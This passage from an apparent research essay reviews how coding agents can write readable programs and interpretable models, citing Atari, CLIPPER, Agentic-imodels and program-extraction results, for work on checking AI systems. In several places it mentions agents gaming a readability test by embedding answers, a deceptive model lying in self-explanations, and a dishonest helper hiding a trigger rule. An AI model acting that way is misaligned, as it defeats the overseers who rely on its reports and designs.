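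Weng (2026), in a personal blog post titled *Learning Beyond Gradients*, went further with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One program Codex wrote for Breakout got stuck at 387 points because the ball was looping without hitting new bricks. After studying a video of the game, Codex added a rule that shifts the paddle's target when the program has not scored for a long time, which raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and an adjustment for the last few bricks raised it to 864, the maximum. People can read each rule, remove it and see what happens.

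Weng then ran the agent on 57 Atari games without step-by-step help. The programs' median score across games, with each score measured relative to a human baseline, was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO. For the programs, he used the better of two kinds of input for each game. He did not count the compute the agent used to write and revise the code, so the comparison gives no compute multiplier. It suggests, however, that readable programs can come close to a standard neural method across many games.

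Some failures are more informative than the median. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of precise moves, the best run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed list of 86 actions. Anyone can read the list, but it contains no method for recovering if something goes wrong. Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a large test of photo recognition, with Python code that uses no neural network. For robots, he suggests leaving perception to small networks and writing the rules, memory and safety limits as code. Stockfish similarly combines readable search with opaque evaluation of positions. Wentworth's warning about misleading labels would apply to the networks' outputs.

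A program can even outperform a more capable model than the one that wrote it. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for 16 one-player text games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 playing the games directly with high reasoning. They cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. But the programs beat GPT-5.2 in only three games, lost in five and tied in eight, so their higher average came from a few large wins. Two-player games were much harder, because a good program would also need its own model of the game to search ahead.

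In all these experiments, each readable program has one skill, and it still takes an opaque model to write a program with a new skill. The parity argument is about the general ability to acquire skills, so hundreds of good game-playing programs would not refute it. Programs like these could still reduce the number of jobs for which anyone has to trust an opaque model directly.

### Rules learned from data

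Coding agents can also improve the kind of model that Rudin recommends. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system called CLIPPER, which asks a language model for one rule at a time. In each round, the model sees up to 100 labelled examples and writes a rule that picks out positive cases. An ordinary program then tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight of about

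½ ln(p / q)

where p and q are the weighted shares of the data that the rule picks out correctly and incorrectly. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.10, the weight is 0.55. The next round gives more importance to the examples that the rules still get wrong. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply, without calling a language model.

With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional algorithm given samples of the same size. Its median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the settings, which is few enough for a person to inspect. CLIPPER tended to make more errors when the researchers replaced meaningful names in the data with arbitrary labels. This suggests that some of the opaque language model's prior knowledge, for instance about which facts go with a high income, had ended up in rules that people can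 check.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other interpretable methods, so their results do not show whether it can match neural networks. They also mention a case in which readable code was preferable to an opaque judge. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text-matching patterns that sorted the attackers' messages. They did not ask the agents to sort the messages directly because METR had found that AI agents could be too charitable about other agents' reasoning and deception. A person can check what a text pattern matches without trusting the agent that suggested it.

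Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, came closer to having AI invent new interpretable methods. They asked coding agents to design new types of model for predicting numbers from tables, and scored each design on accuracy and readability. To measure readability, they gave a language model a printed description of a fitted model and asked questions about it. If the description was

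y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

for example, the language model might have to work out the prediction for x₀ = 2 when the other inputs are zero, which is 5.97.

The agents produced 467 designs. The researchers ranked these and 16 existing methods by accuracy on 65 datasets, with average ranks scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Average rank for accuracy (lower is better) | Readability questions answered correctly |
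|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, an opaque neural network | 0.16 | 17% |
| One of the agents' designs | 0.19 | 71% |
| The most readable existing models | 0.60 to 0.82 | up to 69% |

By these measures, the agents almost eliminated the trade-off between accuracy and readability. However, ranks do not show how much the models' errors differ, and each dataset had at most 1,000 rows. More importantly, a language model judged the readability, and a description it can follow may still be too long or tedious for a person. The researchers also had to tell the agents not to write the answers to the readability questions into the descriptions, and they kept 157 questions out of the design process to catch agents that did.

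### Programs recovered from trained networks

An agent that writes a program from scratch may miss methods that a neural network would have found. The alternative is to train the network first and then extract its method, which is one of the routes Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) did this with small recurrent networks. Its system converts a network's internal state into whole numbers, records how each input changes them, and searches for a short formula that produces the same changes. For instance, a network that adds binary numbers only has to store whether to carry a one, so its state could reduce to 0 or 1.

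The system recovered a working program for 32 of 62 tasks (52%). GPT-4 solved 30 by writing the programs itself, but the extraction method solved 13 that GPT-4 could not. However, extraction worked on networks whose state fits into a few whole numbers, while a language model's state for a single token is a list of thousands of numbers. GPT-4 is also a weak standard now, and today's coding agents would probably solve far more of the tasks directly, which leaves less for extraction to add on simple problems.

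### Using models to explain models

If an opaque model could explain another network reliably, developers might not need a separate interpretable system. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote labels for neurons, but most of the labels predicted the neurons' activity poorly. Researchers have since given AI more of the work. Gemini wrote the rules for single weights in the study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, and Cammarata used AI agents to re-examine the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled.

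The results on weights also show that most of the explanations that seemed to work on the original text failed the researchers' strictest test on new text. Three-fifths failed in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, and almost nine-tenths in the ordinary story model.

A fixed program tested the rules, so these failures were visible however many bad rules Gemini proposed. This comes close to meeting Filan's condition that people must trust whatever reads a network, since the opaque model only makes suggestions. The condition is harder to meet when agents run a whole analysis, because they also choose which parts to study, which tests to run and what to report. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a research direction that needs its own guardrails.

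Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model explain itself in conversation as a teacher would, keeping track of what the user already knows and offering clarifications before the user asks. They accept that this depends on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they prefer direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two, though this is still only a proposal. Researchers would change parts of a model while asking it to explain the effects, so a model that lied would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see.

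### Agents as researchers

The evidence on whether AI agents can do research depends heavily on how researchers judge success. In Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, agents outperformed experienced researchers on a problem where they could measure their results and improve them.

Agents have done worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a general success rate, and newer models may do better.

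Inventing an interpretable kind of AI would involve both sorts of work. Once someone has proposed a new layer or training rule, agents can probably write the code, run the experiments and tune the settings. That would relieve much of the labour shortage in the parity argument's first premise. It is less clear that agents can decide which idea deserves years of effort, or recognise when an encouraging result does not support their conclusion.

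### When a program is too long to understand

A program can be too long for people to understand even if each line is readable. The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, involved 535,496 lines of code. At 200 lines an hour and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 16 months just to read it, compared with about 40 minutes for the best Pong program.

A readable program with the abilities of a language model could be far longer than the Bun port. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B covers about 3.3 million neuron poles. If a single line of code could replace each pole, which is a generous assumption, the program would be about six times as long. One person could read it in a little over eight years, and a team could read it in months, but working out how the lines interact would be much harder.

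Weng argues that 500 lines in well-separated modules can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. The Pong program by Kuang and colleagues grew from 49 lines to 131 as it improved, and the number of independent paths through it rose from 2 to 16. Weng warns that rules can pile up until even the agent can no longer maintain them, so he told his agents to simplify the code after every new best score and check that the score held.

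Another safeguard is to limit what the agent can write. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) requires the controllers for all 14 of its games to use the same restricted language, so that each is a small program people can inspect and edit. Such a limit may also reduce performance by excluding the best program.

Formal proofs can cover programs that are too long to read, but as with Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a proof establishes only the specific property being proved. A proof that Google's scheduling rule never divides by zero, for example, would not show whether the rule wastes capacity.

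### Which parts of the design people can check cheaply

Using an opaque model to help build a system is safest when people can easily check the result and an undetected mistake would do little harm. Developing Google's scheduling rule met both conditions, but designing an interpretable frontier model meets them only in part.

Testing a design on small models costs little. An AlphaEvolve search needs thousands of language-model suggestions and can spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. Training Steerling-8B took roughly 1,600 times that much chip time, so training a model of that size for each of 1,000 candidates would cost about $320 million at $2 per chip-hour. Agents would therefore have to search among much smaller models, and the compute multiplier they measured could change at larger scales. Developers would have to train a few of the best designs at increasing sizes to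 see whether it does.

Readability is easier to fake than capability. An agent scored on readability has an incentive to find designs that pass the test, whether or not people understand them. This can happen without any scheming, because the search will keep any design that happens to exploit a weakness in the test. Using another language model as the judge makes the search practical but adds the judge's own errors. People would have to test at least the final designs, by predicting what each one will do on new inputs. If 20 people spent two hours on each of ten designs, the testing would take 400 hours, which would cost very little compared with training.

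Such a test could still miss a hidden rule like the one in Filan's RSA-2048 example. A flawed or dishonest helper could do the most harm through such a rule, because people might trust the new system with work they would never have given an opaque one. Opaque models could do most of the searching and engineering, but people or tools they already trust would still have to check that the finished system contains nothing dangerous. To check this, they need a system short or regular enough to examine in full, and no coding agent has yet produced one with abilities close to those of a frontier model.
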